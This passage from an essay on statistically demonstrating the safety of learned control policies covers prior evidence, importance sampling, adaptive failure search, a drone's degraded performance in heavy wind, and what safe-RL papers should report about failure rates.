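This reaches 95% when t is about 0.75/b, a quarter of the 3/b that the ordinary bound requires. For a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the test shrinks from 34,000 years to about 8,500. If the engineers begin with only 50% confidence, they still need almost the full 34,000 years. If they begin with 95%, they need no test, but their conclusion rests entirely on the earlier evidence.

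Prior evidence therefore reduces the testing needed by several orders of magnitude only when it nearly establishes the claim already, and such evidence is easy to overrate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody systematically records how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. They also say that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed in 2011 about how much reliability they could claim for a system on the grounds that its developers had followed the practices recommended for a given safety integrity level.

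Some practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether because nobody can demonstrate the required values. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone calculates it, and that if the calculation gives little ground for confidence in a new system, regulators and the public are better off knowing. That seems right, and it applies equally to a learned policy with a safety filter, where the calculation would show how much of the claim depends on the filter's assumptions.

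### Making rare failures common in the test

Importance sampling shortens a test by making dangerous situations more frequent and then correcting for the change. If a situation has probability f in service and probability q in the test, each failure in that situation counts as f/q of a failure.

Suppose a person steps in front of a robot in one episode out of 10,000, and the robot hits them one time in 100. The collision probability is one in a million per episode. Ordinary testing would need about 100 million episodes to observe 100 collisions, which is enough for a typical error of 10%. If the tester makes a person step out in half of the episodes instead, about 100 collisions occur in 20,000 episodes, so the test is 5,000 times shorter. Each collision is then weighted by the real frequency of a person stepping out divided by the frequency in the test, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated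 collision probability is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is still one in a million.

However, the method speeds up the search only for the danger the tester has thought of. In 10,000 of the 20,000 episodes, nobody steps out. If none of those episodes has a collision, the 95% upper limit on collisions from any other cause is 3 in 10,000 per episode, which is 300 times the estimated rate of one in a million for pedestrians. A paper that reported only the pedestrian estimate would greatly overstate how well the robot had been tested.

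#### Climbing towards a failure

Adaptive methods search for dangerous situations. VentureBeat describes one called neural bridge sampling, from researchers at MIT, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. It looks for conditions that bring the system closer to failure, then searches from there for worse ones. Aman Sinha, one of the lead developers, calls this a "ladder toward the failure regions". The tester supplies the conditions and receives a score for each run, so a manufacturer can have its system tested without revealing how it works.

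The statistical advantage comes from estimating one tiny probability as the product of several larger ones. In an idealised example, a tester defines six stages between normal driving and a collision, and one run in ten at each stage reaches the next. The collision probability is therefore 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, the tester can estimate it from 6,000 runs with a typical error of about 23%. Ordinary testing would need about 18 million runs for the same precision. Real searches save fewer runs, because runs that start from similar conditions are not independent.

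The ladder needs intermediate stages. For a robot approaching a visible obstacle, distance provides them, since every collision follows a near miss. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software often fails when a particular combination of events triggers a fault, with no gradual increase in stress beforehand. A neural network that suddenly misreads one unusual pattern of sensor readings might likewise give the search no intermediate stages to follow. In that case, finding no failures is weak evidence of safety, even after millions of runs.

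Like ordinary testing, adaptive search also depends on the simulator. It can find the worst situation the simulator can produce, but it needs a realistic estimate of how often that situation occurs in service. An error in that estimate causes a proportional error in the estimated failure rate. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the tester assumed, the true collision rate from that cause is ten times the estimate.

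### The same policy in calm air and heavy wind

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the same operating system can fail much more often at one site than at another, and the models available in 1993 could not predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

An experiment with a drone shows how large the difference can be for a learned policy. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a paper funded by the US Army, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) present a procedure for assessing such policies before use. They divide the navigation task into subtasks and ask how the policy's actions could be unsafe in each, for instance by coming too late or stopping too soon. They then test the policy under disturbances such as sensor and control noise, missing observations, delayed inputs and changes in the surroundings.

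The drone's success rate was 100% in the baseline condition, 90% with a new type of obstacle, and 55% in heavy wind. It always kept the minimum separation in the baseline condition but violated it in both of the altered conditions. When Senczyszyn and colleagues added wind to the training, the success rate in wind rose to 95%.

The overall failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs. If success means keeping the minimum separation, the original policy fails in 45% of windy flights. If one flight in 100 has heavy wind, wind causes failures on 0.45% of all flights, even if the drone never fails in calm air. A baseline test of any length would not reveal these failures. To reduce them to one in 10,000 flights, the operator would have to limit flights in heavy wind to one in 4,500.

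The presentation does not give the number of flights, and this omission matters most for the 100% result. Twenty successful flights, for example, would leave an upper limit of 14% on the failure probability even in baseline conditions. The improvement to 95% also came from a retrained policy, and the presentation does not include baseline or new-obstacle results for that policy.

The experiment is useful because it identifies specific weaknesses that the developers can address. They can train the drone for wind, as Senczyszyn and colleagues did, or restrict when it may fly. An average over all conditions would have hidden the reason for the failures.

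### What should a paper report?

A paper can give readers what they need to calculate a failure rate without making any claim to meet a safety standard. Most of it requires little extra work:

- the number of test episodes and the number with a violation, separately for each trained policy;
- a 95% upper limit on the violation probability, especially when the observed number is zero;
- whether the policy was fixed during the test, and whether it chose actions as it would in service;
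- how the experimenters chose the policy, and whether they tested it on new episodes afterwards;
- the length of a time step and the total hours of simulated operation;
- the number of separate incidents as well as unsafe steps, with collisions apart from milder violations;
- the results under each test condition, with an estimate of how often that condition occurs in the intended use;
- which harmful events the cost function or the simulator leaves out.

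Some researchers already measure more than mean cost. Scherer evaluates policies in Safety-Gymnasium with deep statistical model checking, which runs a trained policy repeatedly to estimate quantities such as its survival probability with high statistical confidence. Wagner and colleagues report the violation-free share alongside mean cost.

A useful result might read: "We fixed this policy before the test. It completed 100,000 new episodes, or 556 simulated hours, without touching a moving object. The 95% upper limit is 0.0054 contacts per hour in these conditions." The test would take 100 million steps, compared with the 500 million that Tomilin and colleagues use for a single training run. Simulating them would take less than two minutes at CRAX's top speed, or under an hour and a half in Safety-Gymnasium at 20,000 steps per second. The limit would still be 5.7 orders of magnitude above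 10⁻⁸ per hour.
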